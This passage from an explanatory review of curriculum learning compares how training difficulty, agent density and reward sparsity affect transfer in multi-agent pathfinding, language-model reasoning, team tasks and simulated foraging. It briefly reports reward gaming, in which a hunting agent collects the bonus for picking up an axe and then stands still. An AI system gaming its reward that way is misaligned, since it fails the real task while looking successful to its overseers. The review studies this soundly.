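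A neural network scores the possible moves in every cell once per step, using the map and the current traffic. The policy combines these scores with precomputed distances to each agent's goal. The scores for each cell depend on its surroundings, so the network's inputs are similar with 140 agents or 10,000 if they are equally crowded. On a map of 256 by 256 cells where a fifth of the cells were obstacles, 10,000 agents completed 47.5 goals per step, more than with any other method tested. Without the learned scores, the same system completed 0.4 goals per step.

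Those 10,000 agents were at least 70 times as many as in training, but they filled 19 per cent of the free cells, which is within the training range of 17 to 34 per cent. Choe also tested denser settings, including a map of 32 by 32 cells. The last column of the table gives the average size of the largest group of agents linked by competition for the same cells.

| Setting | Agents | Free cells occupied | Largest competing group |
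|---|---|---|---|
| Training | up to 140 | 17–34% | 4 |
| Large map | 16,000 | 31% | 33 |
| Large map | 20,000 | 38% | 3,641 |
| Small map | 700 | 85% | 97 |
| Small map | 800 | 98% | 521 |

Doubling the number of agents on the large map to 20,000 reduced their total output by almost a third, to 32.6 goals per step. On the small map, output fell from 7.7 goals per step with 700 agents to 4.0 with 800.

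Choe proposes an explanation for these abrupt declines. Before the agents move, the policy repeatedly adjusts their preferences so that no cell attracts too many of them. A few dozen adjustments are enough when four agents compete for neighbouring cells, but not when A competes with B, B with C and so on through thousands of agents. In that case, many agents choose conflicting moves, which the simulator cancels.

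The group sizes fit this account, and so does an experiment that left the trained network unchanged. With 16 times as many adjustments, output with 20,000 agents rose from 32.6 to 42.0 goals per step. It reached 54.1 when agents whose moves had been cancelled could also choose again. So a large part of the decline came from how the system resolved conflicts rather than from what the network had learned at lower densities. The remedy was slow, taking about 300 milliseconds per step instead of 23. It was also unreliable, with results ranging from 40.0 to 67.5 across three separately trained policies.

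Occupancy alone doesn't predict where the decline begins. Choe's policy still worked fairly well on the small map at 85 per cent, far above anything in training, but was already struggling on the large map at 38 per cent. Perhaps longer journeys on the large map let jams build up and spread. At 98 per cent some loss is unavoidable, since 800 agents leave only 19 cells empty. But a rival method trained on the same map with 400 agents completed 6.4 goals per step at that occupancy, so more was possible than the 4.0 that Choe's policy first achieved.

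Choe did not train a policy at these extreme densities, so we don't know whether dense training would have prevented the jams. The reward would at least not have encouraged the agents to stand still, because it doesn't penalize cancelled moves. The layout of the training maps strongly affected performance even at ordinary densities. With 10,000 agents on a street map of Berlin, a policy trained on warehouse-like maps completed 7.2 goals per step, while the one trained on streets, random obstacles and narrow passages completed 33.0.

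## Do language models trained on easier problems solve harder ones?

Language models trained on easier problems often improve on slightly harder ones, but the benefit usually fades as the gap in difficulty grows. When a model can already solve some of the hard problems, training on hard problems usually works at least as well, as training in a dense crowd did for the navigating robot. The evidence comes mainly from small open models, some trained to imitate given answers and others trained by reinforcement on their own attempts. The training method can change the result.

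### What stands in for density

In written problems, the closest equivalent to the density of walls or pillars is the number of irrelevant facts or interacting elements around the ones that matter. Researchers more often measure difficulty by counting the steps in a solution, the digits in a number or the blank cells in a Sudoku. Others measure how often models fail, or ask a stronger model to rate how hard the problems are.

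Human and model-based measures of difficulty can disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models and compared it with measures based on human judgement. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, those with more steps tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08, but the MATH problems used all came from the dataset's highest difficulty level, which may have left too little variation for a pattern to appear.

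School grade was also a poor guide to difficulty. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong.

### Ten levels of measured difficulty

Kordi and colleagues used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and predicts

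P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

A language model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to between 4,354 and 5,870 language models per dataset, then divided the questions in each of the six datasets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

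The researchers used supervised learning to train seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. They then tested each model on the other nine groups and compared the results with its scores before training.

Gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training data and shrank on easier and harder ones, sometimes turning into losses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups but much worse from the sixth group upwards. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on easy ones. GSM8K was a partial exception, since Qwen models trained at one level improved moderately at others, though Llama models mostly did not.

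Questions close to the test difficulty prepared models better than much easier ones, which is evidence against the transfer claim for supervised training. However, the results lack the most direct comparison, training and testing on the same difficulty group. Each group supplied both training and test questions, so the researchers left out the scores of models tested on the group they had trained on. The groups were also small, with about 130 questions each in GSM8K and 76 in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles.

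Another complication is that training on the hardest MATH problems may have worked badly because of how their solutions were written. Training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's score, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by language models. The models solved fewer of the hardest problems, so those problems presumably kept more of the original solutions.

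Earlier studies disagreed about which training difficulty works best. According to Kordi and colleagues, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy problems prepared models almost as well for hard tests as training on hard problems, while Benjamin Pikus and colleagues found in 2025 that the hardest examples worked best. Kordi and colleagues suspect that human difficulty labels explain part of the disagreement, since a set that people consider hard can contain many questions that are easy for models. The training methods also differed, as only Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

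### Five levels of mathematics

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, also trained on one level at a time, but with reinforcement learning. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule to reasoning from first principles. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards correct final answers.

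The paper concludes that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones, but not the reverse. Its example is the larger model, which scored 94.5 per cent on level 1 after training on level 5, but only 52 per cent on level 5 after training on level 1. Before any training, however, the same model scored 95.5 per cent on level 1 and 52 per cent on level 5. Training on one level did not improve the score on the other in either case, so the contrast reflects the difficulty of the tests. Comparing scores within a row of a cross-density table leads to the same mistake.

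A second experiment provides better evidence because it tested all the models on the same separate set of problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the easiest and hardest levels.

| Trained on | 3 billion, level 1 | 3 billion, level 5 | 7 billion, level 1 | 7 billion, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92.5 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 1 | 97.5 | 32.5 | 97.5 | 50.0 |
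| Level 2 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 47.5 |
| Level 3 | 97.5 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 4 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 55.0 |
| Level 5 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 52.5 |

For the smaller model, training on level 1 problems improved performance on level 5 from 22.5 to 32.5 per cent. Training on level 5 itself raised it much further, to 47.5 per cent, but training on level 4 did just as well and level 3 came close. The transfer claim therefore fails for very easy problems and roughly holds for moderately easy ones. For the larger model, no level of training made much difference.

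These scores are imprecise. They move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so the 15-point gap between level 1 and level 5 training is six problems. The researchers also chose the best saved version of each model by its score on the same test, which probably inflates all the trained scores. The averages over all five levels are a little more reliable. Training on level 5 instead of level 1 raised the smaller model's average from 72 to 78.5 per cent and the larger model's from 79 to 81.5.

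### Simple and complicated charts

The contrast was sharper in an experiment on reading charts. *Chart-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text. An easy question required reading a single value, such as the sodium content of sample 34. A hard one required several steps, such as ranking models by running time, finding the point for the second-highest time and reading that model's accuracy off the other axis.

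The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two separate sets of chart questions.

| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| 6,200 easy charts | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| 10 hard charts | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| 448 hard charts | 41.1 | 40.6 |

The losses after easy training are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that easy training had no effect than that it hurt. Hard training clearly helped, and training on ten hard charts produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Ten examples can hardly teach a model much about charts in general, so perhaps they mostly taught it to use skills it already had, such as working through several steps before answering.

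The two training sets also differed in more than difficulty, since they came from different collections, PlotQA and CharXiv, with different kinds of charts and questions. Only the hard set included practice in the multi-step reasoning that MultiChartQA tests. A cleaner experiment would use easy and hard questions about the same charts.

The effect of the hard charts also depended on the training method. Ordinary supervised training on the same 448 charts lowered the two scores to 32.9 and 34.7 per cent. When GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning for the model to imitate, supervised training raised them to 39.1 and 40.3. So hard problems that don't help in supervised training may still help in reinforcement learning, and Kordi and colleagues' results may not carry over from one method to the other.

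### Longer stories and more crowded ones

The number of steps in a problem and the amount of distracting material around them usually rise together, as route length and wall count do in a maze. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. It used program-generated stories about people who give, sell, lend and break objects, with questions such as who owns a ball after Alice gives it to Bob and Bob lends it to Carol.

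*Reasoning depth* is the number of events that affect the object in question, from 1 to 10. *Environment complexity* is how much else is going on, from 1 to 6. A level 1 story follows one object and has 5 to 8 people, while a level 6 story follows five objects and has 18 to 25 people, who often swap them. Environment complexity is a close counterpart to density because a story can become more crowded without lengthening the relevant chain of events.

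The researchers first trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on stories with depths of 1 to 4 and complexity levels 1 and 2, so they knew exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it with GRPO on 220,000 problems spread evenly over selected combinations of depth and complexity. A correct answer earned 0.2 points, plus 0.8 if every reasoning step was also correct, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

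The two main types of problem were *deductive*, in which the model follows events forwards, and *abductive*, in which it infers a missing event or starting fact. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of four versions of the model solved at the first attempt. The tests covered all 60 combinations, with 80 new stories for each.

| Trained on | Deductive | Abductive |
|---|---|---|
| Depths 1–4, all complexity levels | 45.3 | 22.7 |
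| All depths, complexity levels 1–2 | 45.2 | 20.2 |
| Both of these regions | 55.9 | 23.5 |
| Everything except depths 1–4 at levels 1–2 | 56.3 | 17.7 |

The third version never trained on stories that were both long and crowded, although these made up 24 of the 60 test combinations. It still did almost as well on deductive problems as the fourth version, which did train on them. Training on long stories and crowded stories separately may therefore prepare a model for stories that are both. The comparison is imperfect because the fourth version didn't train on the easiest stories, and the overall scores combine easy and hard tests.

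Zhu and colleagues also tested each version on combinations outside its training set. They gave the model 128 attempts at each problem, counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct, and compared the share solved before and after reinforcement learning. On deductive problems, the gains outside the training set were roughly 50 to 70 per cent as large as those inside it.

Abductive problems transferred much worse, and the share solved fell on average outside the training set. Training only on the easiest stories did not help with longer or more crowded ones, where the share solved fell by 0.7 percentage points. Training only on short stories at the two most crowded levels lowered the share by 4.8 points on the other combinations of length and crowding. The largest drop, 17.9 points, was on the easiest stories after training on all the others.

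Zhu and colleagues suggest that transfer is harder on abductive problems because the model must work backwards and match the situations before and after each event. In a crowded story, many irrelevant events can look like the missing event. Training on the same stories can therefore transfer well for one skill and badly for another.

### Mixing compared with ordering

The same study compared fixed mixtures with explicit curricula, once across all six complexity levels (at depths 1 to 4) and once across all ten depths (at complexity levels 1 and 2). Each mixture drew problems from the whole range throughout training. Each curriculum used the same total number of problems but divided the range into three blocks, ordered from easy to hard.

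The mixture's success rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than that of the three-block, easy-to-hard curriculum on the complexity axis and 6.1 points higher on the depth axis. Dividing the curriculum into six blocks made it perform worse. Reversing the three blocks, so that training went from hard to easy, narrowed the mixture's lead to 2.0 and 4.3 points. The usual easy-to-hard order was therefore the worst of the three-block arrangements tested.

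The likely explanation is forgetting, with later training partly overwriting what the model had learned earlier. The easy-to-hard curriculum did relatively well on hard stories and the hard-to-easy one on easy stories. Adding 20 per cent of problems from earlier blocks also helped mainly in easier regions.

This limits what we can conclude about dense tests from the mixture's lead. The overall success rate penalises the easy-to-hard curriculum for forgetting easy stories, but that might not matter to someone preparing a model only for the hardest ones. The lead is also an average over different skills, and the mixture and the curriculum were nearly equal on the two types of problem that involve family relationships instead of events.

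Zhu and colleagues did each training run only once, so the margins of error, about ±0.004, reflect the choice of test problems but not variation between repeated runs. The comparison is also worth repeating with larger models, since they tested schedules only at 107 million parameters. Sigal and colleagues reported the opposite result in robot navigation, where the curriculum did better.

### When hard practice preserves easier skills

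If forgetting is the main cost of a curriculum, the cost should be small when practice on hard problems also maintains easier skills. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, studied this with supervised training, mainly of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- Sudoku, with difficulty measured by the number of blank cells;
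- iGSM, a set of generated mathematics problems, with difficulty measured by reasoning steps;
- KodCode, a set of programming problems, with difficulty measured by how often a GPT model solved them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers under three schedules with the same amount of training. The curriculum went from easy to hard examples, and random training drew from all levels throughout. The mixed schedule followed the curriculum but replaced half of each stage's examples with random ones.

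| Task | Curriculum | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 |
| iGSM | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| KodCode | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

A different schedule won each time. To explain this, Ding and Ye measured how a training step on one level affects the others. Let g<sub>i</sub> be the gradient of the loss on level *i*. A small step on level *j*, with learning rate η, changes the loss on level *i* by about −η · (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>j</sub>). A step on level *i* itself would change it by about −η · (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>). The *relative transfer* from *j* to *i* is the ratio of the two:

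Re(i, j) = (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>j</sub>) / (g<sub>i</sub> · g<sub>i</sub>)

A value of 1 means practising level *j* helps level *i* as much as practising level *i* directly. A value of 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it does harm.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (1, 0) for easy problems and (2, 2) for hard ones. Relative transfer from hard to easy is 2/1 = 2, so a step on hard problems helps the easy ones twice as much as a step on easy problems would. Relative transfer from easy to hard is only 2/8 = 0.25. The angle between the gradients is the same in both directions, so the difference comes entirely from the hard gradient being larger. High transfer from hard problems may therefore partly reflect larger updates rather than more general skills.

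In Sudoku, training on the hardest level had strong positive transfer to all the easier ones. Finishing on hard puzzles therefore preserved the easier skills, and the pure curriculum did best. Transfer was much weaker in iGSM and KodCode, where the model needed to keep practising earlier levels, which is called *replay*. As the table shows, schedules that included earlier levels did best on both tasks.

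The explanation is based on only three tasks and came after the results, so Ding and Ye built a method that uses relative transfer to decide how much replay to include at each stage. It scored 23.1 per cent on Sudoku, 42.8 per cent on iGSM and 61.9 per cent on KodCode, beating the best of the three fixed schedules on each task. This supports the explanation, although tuning the method's several adjustable settings could account for some of the gain.

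The same reasoning may apply to Zhu and colleagues' stories. Abductive skills transferred poorly between regions, and the curriculum trailed the mixture by more on abductive problems (5.3 and 10.1 percentage points) than on deductive ones (4.9 and 7.5).

### Why some hard problems teach nothing

Hard problems helped in the chart experiment, but the large star graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's study taught their model nothing. The way GRPO uses rewards explains how both can happen. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

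A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the model gets no information about which attempt was better.

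If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p<sup>N</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |
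| 100% | 0% | 0% |

This fits the results from *Chart-RL*, which used eight attempts per question. Accuracy on the hard charts began at about 20 per cent and kept improving, while accuracy on the easy ones soon levelled off at about 90 per cent. An average of 90 per cent can also include many questions that the model always answers correctly, which provide no training signal.

It may also explain why Chen and colleagues' smaller model benefited more from practising harder mathematics. Before training, the model solved 92 per cent of the level 1 training problems and 43.5 per cent of the level 5 ones. With the study's five attempts per problem, about a third of level 1 groups would be useful, compared with 93 per cent of level 5 groups, if all the problems within a level were equally hard. The hard problems in both studies were therefore still within reach, unlike the large star graphs. In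 Huang and colleagues' theory, too, a problem gives the strongest signal while the model is partway through learning it.

A problem can also be within reach but too hard to be good practice. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training only on the most crowded or the longest stories generally gave weaker results than training on intermediate ones, as did training only on the easiest stories.

Supervised training doesn't have this limitation, so if it fails on hard examples, there must be another cause, such as answers given without the steps that lead to them.

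More attempts can help with problems that the model rarely solves, but not with those it has no chance of solving, and they take a lot of compute. At a 1 per cent success rate, 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance of including a success, whether they are made in one group or in eight separate groups of eight. Larger groups therefore concentrate attempts on one problem without reducing the compute needed to find a correct answer.

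In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in competitive programming with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After supervised training, they used GRPO on about 9,000 problems of varied difficulty, with eight attempts at each. They then trained on the 72 hardest problems from a smaller set, narrowing these to 50 and then 25. In this second stage, the model made 64 or 80 attempts per problem (the paper gives both figures).

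The table shows the average percentage of problems solved per attempt in contests from two programming websites. The Codeforces problems were much harder.

| Reinforcement learning | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| Varied problems only | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| Hardest problems only | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Varied problems, then the hardest | 65.3 | 18.2 |

Training only on varied problems didn't improve the Codeforces score. Training only on the hardest problems did, but it lowered the LeetCode score. Combining the two stages gave the best result on both. However, the tests had only 32 LeetCode and 33 Codeforces problems, and the two-stage model received more training than the one trained only on the hardest problems.

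The first stage may have helped with hard problems by making the model's attempts more varied, without teaching it how to solve them. After supervised training, its attempts at a problem tended to resemble each other, and the researchers designed the first stage partly to change that. Varied attempts are more likely to include a rare success that training can build on, while 64 attempts with the same mistake are hardly better than one.

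## What happens when the sparse environment is the harder one?

A sparse environment can be harder than a dense one if its elements are food, goals or helpful partners, because the agent finds reward less often. An easy-to-hard curriculum then has to run from dense to sparse. Transfer can still fail, because an agent that trained among plenty of food may never have learned to search for it, just as an agent trained in an empty room never learned to go around a wall.

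### Elements that help the agent

In the merging study, extra cars made the goal harder to reach, but extra food makes it easier. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) placed food at different distances from simulated foragers, treating a distance of 4 as a rich environment and 21 as a scarce one. A random walk covered only about 7, so an untrained agent could stumble on the nearby food. No agent reached the distant food on its first trial.

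Extra agents can help or hinder learning, depending on the task's rules. In Spread, a simulated task, agents must move to cover a set of landmarks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) increased the team from three agents to six, and learning became harder. With rare rewards, none of the tested algorithms solved the six-agent version. The standard task has as many landmarks as agents, so a larger team usually has more to do. If the number of landmarks stays the same, each extra agent adds another chance to cover one.

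### Why small teams learned nothing

In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2025) aimed to train a team of eight agents on a version of Spread that had eight landmarks whatever the team's size. At each step, the agents shared a reward equal to the number of landmarks they covered, but they got nothing unless they covered at least four.

A rough calculation shows how much team size matters at the start. Suppose each untrained agent has a 10 per cent chance of being on a landmark at any given moment, with all eight landmarks equally likely. (The 10 per cent is invented.)

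| Agents | Chance that the team earns a reward at that moment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 7% |

Earlier studies of agent teams often started with a few agents and added more, on the assumption that small teams are easier to coordinate. In this task, that schedule and training with eight agents from the start both scored 0. Zhao and colleagues argue that starting small makes the problem worse because small teams have even less chance of earning a reward. This is plausible, but two scores of 0 can't confirm it. In an earlier version of the study, every curriculum used at least six agents, so the schedule may also have covered only a narrow range of team sizes.

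### Choosing the team size by learning progress

The paper proposes SPMARL (self-paced multi-agent reinforcement learning), which adjusts the team size during training. It samples team sizes from a probability distribution that ranges from 6 to 20 and initially has a mean of 10. In each round, it draws team sizes, trains the shared policy on them and checks the average return.

While the return is below a threshold, 50 in this task, SPMARL shifts the distribution towards team sizes with high *learning progress*:

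LP(c) = ½ · average of (R − V)²

Here *c* is the team size, R is the return the team collects from a given state onwards, and V is the return its network predicted. Once the average return reaches the threshold of 50, the method moves the distribution towards the target of eight agents, but only as fast as it can without letting the return drop back below the threshold. A separate limit on each update prevents sudden jumps.

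Learning progress is highest where the agent receives reward some of the time, and noisy returns can also raise it. The same is true of the loss that Tan and colleagues tracked in Procgen.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested SPRLM, a version that searches for team sizes with high returns instead. They see two problems with this approach. With an unlimited number of agents, random movement would earn the full reward, leaving nothing to learn. And because the agents share one reward, it is harder in a large team to work out whose actions earned it.

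They compared the methods on two other tasks. In the XOR game, 20 players must all choose different actions to earn a reward. In a StarCraft battle, a team of five must defeat five opponents, and only the final result counts. The table shows scores on the target task averaged over all of training, so it favours methods that learn early.

| Training | Eight landmarks | XOR game | StarCraft, win rate |
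|---|---|---|---|
| Target team size only | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed schedule | 0 | 26.8 | 25% |
| ALP-GMM | 24.7 | 104.8 | 55% |
| SPRLM | 27.5 | 141.5 | 54% |
| SPMARL | 33.4 | 143.1 | 55% |

ALP-GMM is an existing method that picks team sizes where returns are changing fastest. In the landmark task, it kept training mostly with more than 14 agents and never settled on eight, the target size. Its teams still scored 24.7 with eight agents, while teams trained directly with eight scored 0. This resembles the transfer claim with the densities reversed, since training in crowded settings prepared agents for a sparser one better than training at the target size did.

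Training on a fixed mixture of team sizes also worked. In the earlier version of the study, Zhao and colleagues drew sizes at random throughout training, averaging about 11 agents. To their surprise, the resulting policy did well with eight agents, even without a schedule. They didn't report when it mastered each team size, so we can't tell whether it learned the large teams first.

The XOR game reverses the relationship between team size and difficulty. If *n* players each choose at random among *n* actions, the chance that all their choices differ is

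n! / n<sup>n</sup>

This probability is 1 in 2 for two players, about 1 in 65 for six and about 1 in 43 million for twenty. Here, training with the fixed schedule, which added players over time, eventually found the best policy. The number of agents therefore has no fixed relationship to difficulty, even within one study using one algorithm.

A schedule can also start at the easy end and still work poorly. In StarCraft, the fixed schedule went the other way, from 15 agents down to five. It won far more often during training than the other methods, but its average win rate on the target task was less than half SPMARL's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit in large teams. The fixed pace could be another reason, since SPMARL reduces the team as soon as the agents perform well enough.

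### Twenty-four boxes, then one

An agent trained with plenty of reward can also fail when reward becomes scarce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control*, Souza and Velho (2020) trained a simulated dog to collect boxes in a field 110 metres square. In the experiments below, the dog saw only a small image of what was in front of it and was trained with PPO.

They used two kinds of reward. The sparse reward gave the dog 1 point per box. The other, which they called per-action reward, also gave it a small reward for every movement towards a box. Both subtracted a tiny amount for each step and 1 point for leaving the field. The table shows how many boxes the dog collected over up to a million test steps, with a new box appearing whenever it collected one.

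| Training | Test with 1 box | Test with 24 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 boxes, sparse reward | 12 | 7,119 |
| 1 box, per-action reward | 2,883 | 6,163 |

The dog learned from the sparse reward when there were 24 boxes, but never when there was only one. The paper reports two single-box runs with sparse reward. One collected 4 boxes and the other collected none, though the dogs in those runs received a list of numbers, including the direction to the box, instead of an image.

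One box offers less to collect than 24, so the fair comparison is on the single-box test. There, the dog trained with 24 boxes collected 12 boxes and the dog trained with one collected 2,883, so the single-box task was learnable. But the two dogs also had different rewards. With the sparse reward, training on one box failed too, so this experiment doesn't show that training directly on it would have done better under equal conditions.

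The dog's behaviour explains the low score. Souza and Velho saw it usually run in circles until it was close enough to notice the box. The dog that trained on one box with per-action reward ran to the opposite side of the field when it couldn't see a box. The nearest of 24 randomly scattered boxes is about 11 metres away on average, compared with about 57 metres for a single box. Running in circles works well enough at 11 metres, so the first dog had little reason to learn to search. In a smaller field with one box, the same dog collected 1,502.

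The dog had learned a shortcut, like the language model that practised on small star graphs, but the dog's shortcut came from training in the dense environment. Souza and Velho did each training run only once, so the evidence is limited, but a gap between 12 and 2,883 is unlikely to be chance. They suggest starting with many boxes and removing them as the dog improves, but they did not test this.

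### A world that becomes less helpful

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*. They made the training world more favourable, which they call *environment shaping*, then scored the agent in the original world. In their hunting task, the agent must pick up an axe and catch a deer. The deer in the original world run away, but the shaped world also contained easy deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had caught these, only the difficult ones remained.

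The agent therefore made the world harder by succeeding, and nobody had to schedule the change. This differs from an implicit curriculum as defined here, because the training environment changes. It also differs from the dog's tests, where the boxes reappeared and so never ran out.

The other tasks made the world favourable in different ways. In one, food appeared close to the agent at first and farther away later. In another, factory workers initially brought materials to the agent. Only the hunting task clearly added helpful elements, so most of the evidence is about how easily the agent can reach reward rather than how dense the environment is.

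The agents trained in one continuous life, without a reset after each success or failure. This makes exploration harder, because an agent can get stuck in a corner and stay there. In the factory task, Co-Reyes and colleagues measured how long an agent moving at random took to earn its first reward:

| Training world | Average steps to first reward |
|---|---|
| Original | 908 |
| Workers move around at random | 657 |
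| Workers bring materials | 407 |

The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 480, 427 and 223 steps. A simple calculation in the paper shows why the savings can be much larger in longer tasks. Suppose the agent must complete *k* subtasks in a row, each requiring H correct moves, and each move is one of A possible actions. A random agent's difficulty in reaching the reward grows roughly as

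A<sup>kH</sup>

If the world initially lets the agent practise the last subtask alone, and then adds the earlier ones in turn, this becomes roughly

k · A<sup>H</sup>

With four actions, three subtasks and five moves per subtask, the first figure is about 1.1 billion and the second is 3,072. The calculation assumes that the agent masters each subtask before starting the next.

Agents trained with environment shaping did better on all five tasks in the original world, averaged over ten runs. They also did better than agents trained in the original world with extra rewards for getting close to useful objects or picking them up. Agents sometimes learned the wrong behaviour from those rewards. One hunting agent earned the bonus for picking up the axe and then stood still.

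Random movement in the world also helped. In one comparison, agents solved none of the test tasks after training in a static world and 70 per cent after training in a changing one. The test world was static, so the less predictable world gave better training here, the reverse of the main Pac-Man result. This is probably because agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck kept meeting new situations as objects moved. Too much movement hurt, and agents did worse with a 50 per cent chance of movement per step than with a 10 per cent chance.

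### Which kind of rarity slows learning?

Reward can be rare because few actions lead to it, or because it arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call the first spatial sparsity and the second temporal sparsity. "Spatial" here refers to how precisely the agent must act, not to the number of objects in a room.

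They study a mathematical model in which an agent tries to reach a target. It chooses a series of movements, which add up to its final position, and its reward is approximately

g · (κ / 2π)<sup>D/2</sup> · e<sup>−κ · distance² / 2</sup>

The distance is from the final position to the target, D is the number of spatial dimensions, and *g* sets the size of the reward. A large κ means a small target. A separate penalty discourages fast movement.

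If the agent's aim starts far from the target, almost none of its attempts land close enough to show which way to adjust. The time it needs to learn grows approximately as

e<sup>r²/2</sup> / r²

where *r* is the initial distance divided by the effective size of the target. Random exploration increases the effective size, because some attempts land nearer the target than the agent's average aim. By this formula, raising *r* from 4 to 6 makes learning take nearly 10,000 times as long. Adding dimensions also increases the time exponentially.

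In the model, the agent first learns to reach the target and then straightens its path to save effort. This second phase takes extra time, but the remaining error shrinks exponentially at the same rate however many movements come before the reward.

That result depends on the movements adding up, so that if one is too short, another can make up for it. In a maze or a long chain of calculations, one wrong step can ruin the attempt, so successful attempts also become rarer as the sequence gets longer. The result therefore doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who found exponentially small gradients on long problems. The model is also simpler than most reinforcement-learning tasks, because the agent chooses all its movements in advance and learns a separate set of parameters for each.

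Vastola and Rajan also found two ways to avoid the exponential slowdown. The first is to explore widely when the aim is poor and less widely as it improves. Learning time then grows only with the cube of the initial distance, so the same increase from 4 to 6 would make learning take a little over three times as long. Learning time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The second way needs no schedule. In a fuller version of the model, the target moves from episode to episode, and the agent receives information that predicts where it will be. When this information varies a lot, the agent's responses to it become less accurate early in training. Its attempts scatter more widely and hit the target more often, then the scatter shrinks as its average aim improves. Vastola and Rajan call this an implicit curriculum. The agent's own scattered attempts provide the easy early stage,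 so it doesn't need easier environments.

Under this model, the effect of density may depend on how the added elements change the target. Extra boxes give the dog more places to succeed, somewhat like enlarging the target, while extra walls can leave fewer routes that work, more like shrinking it.

### More frequent rewards in the same environment

The phrase "sparse to dense" can also describe a change in rewards alone. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, compared four reward schedules. One rewarded the agent only at the goal, one also rewarded progress towards it, and two switched between these systems during training. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state s′ was

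γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is higher closer to the goal and γ is the usual discount on future reward. This form leaves the best policy unchanged.

In a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal, agents that switched from sparse to frequent rewards scored 94 at the best of three switching times and about 66 at the other two. Agents with frequent rewards throughout scored 64, while those with sparse rewards throughout, or a switch from frequent to sparse, scored 0. Choosing the best of three times favours the switching method, but its other two scores were still no worse than the score for frequent rewards throughout.

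Park and colleagues suggest that the early phase encourages free exploration. The schedule changed only how often the agent received reward within a task, not how many obstacles or goals the task contained, so the results provide no evidence about whether to train in sparse or dense environments.

### Test an untrained agent first

Before calling either end of a density range easy, experimenters should measure how often an untrained agent succeeds there. They can run it for, say, 1,000 episodes at each density, with the same time limit and the reward they plan to use in training. They should record the share of episodes with a success and the number of steps before the first success. They should count penalties and bonuses for partial progress separately, since an agent can collect a bonus without completing the task.

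If an agent never succeeds in 1,000 episodes, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. That might be enough for learning to start in a run of millions of episodes, so having no successes in a short test doesn't prove that direct training will fail.

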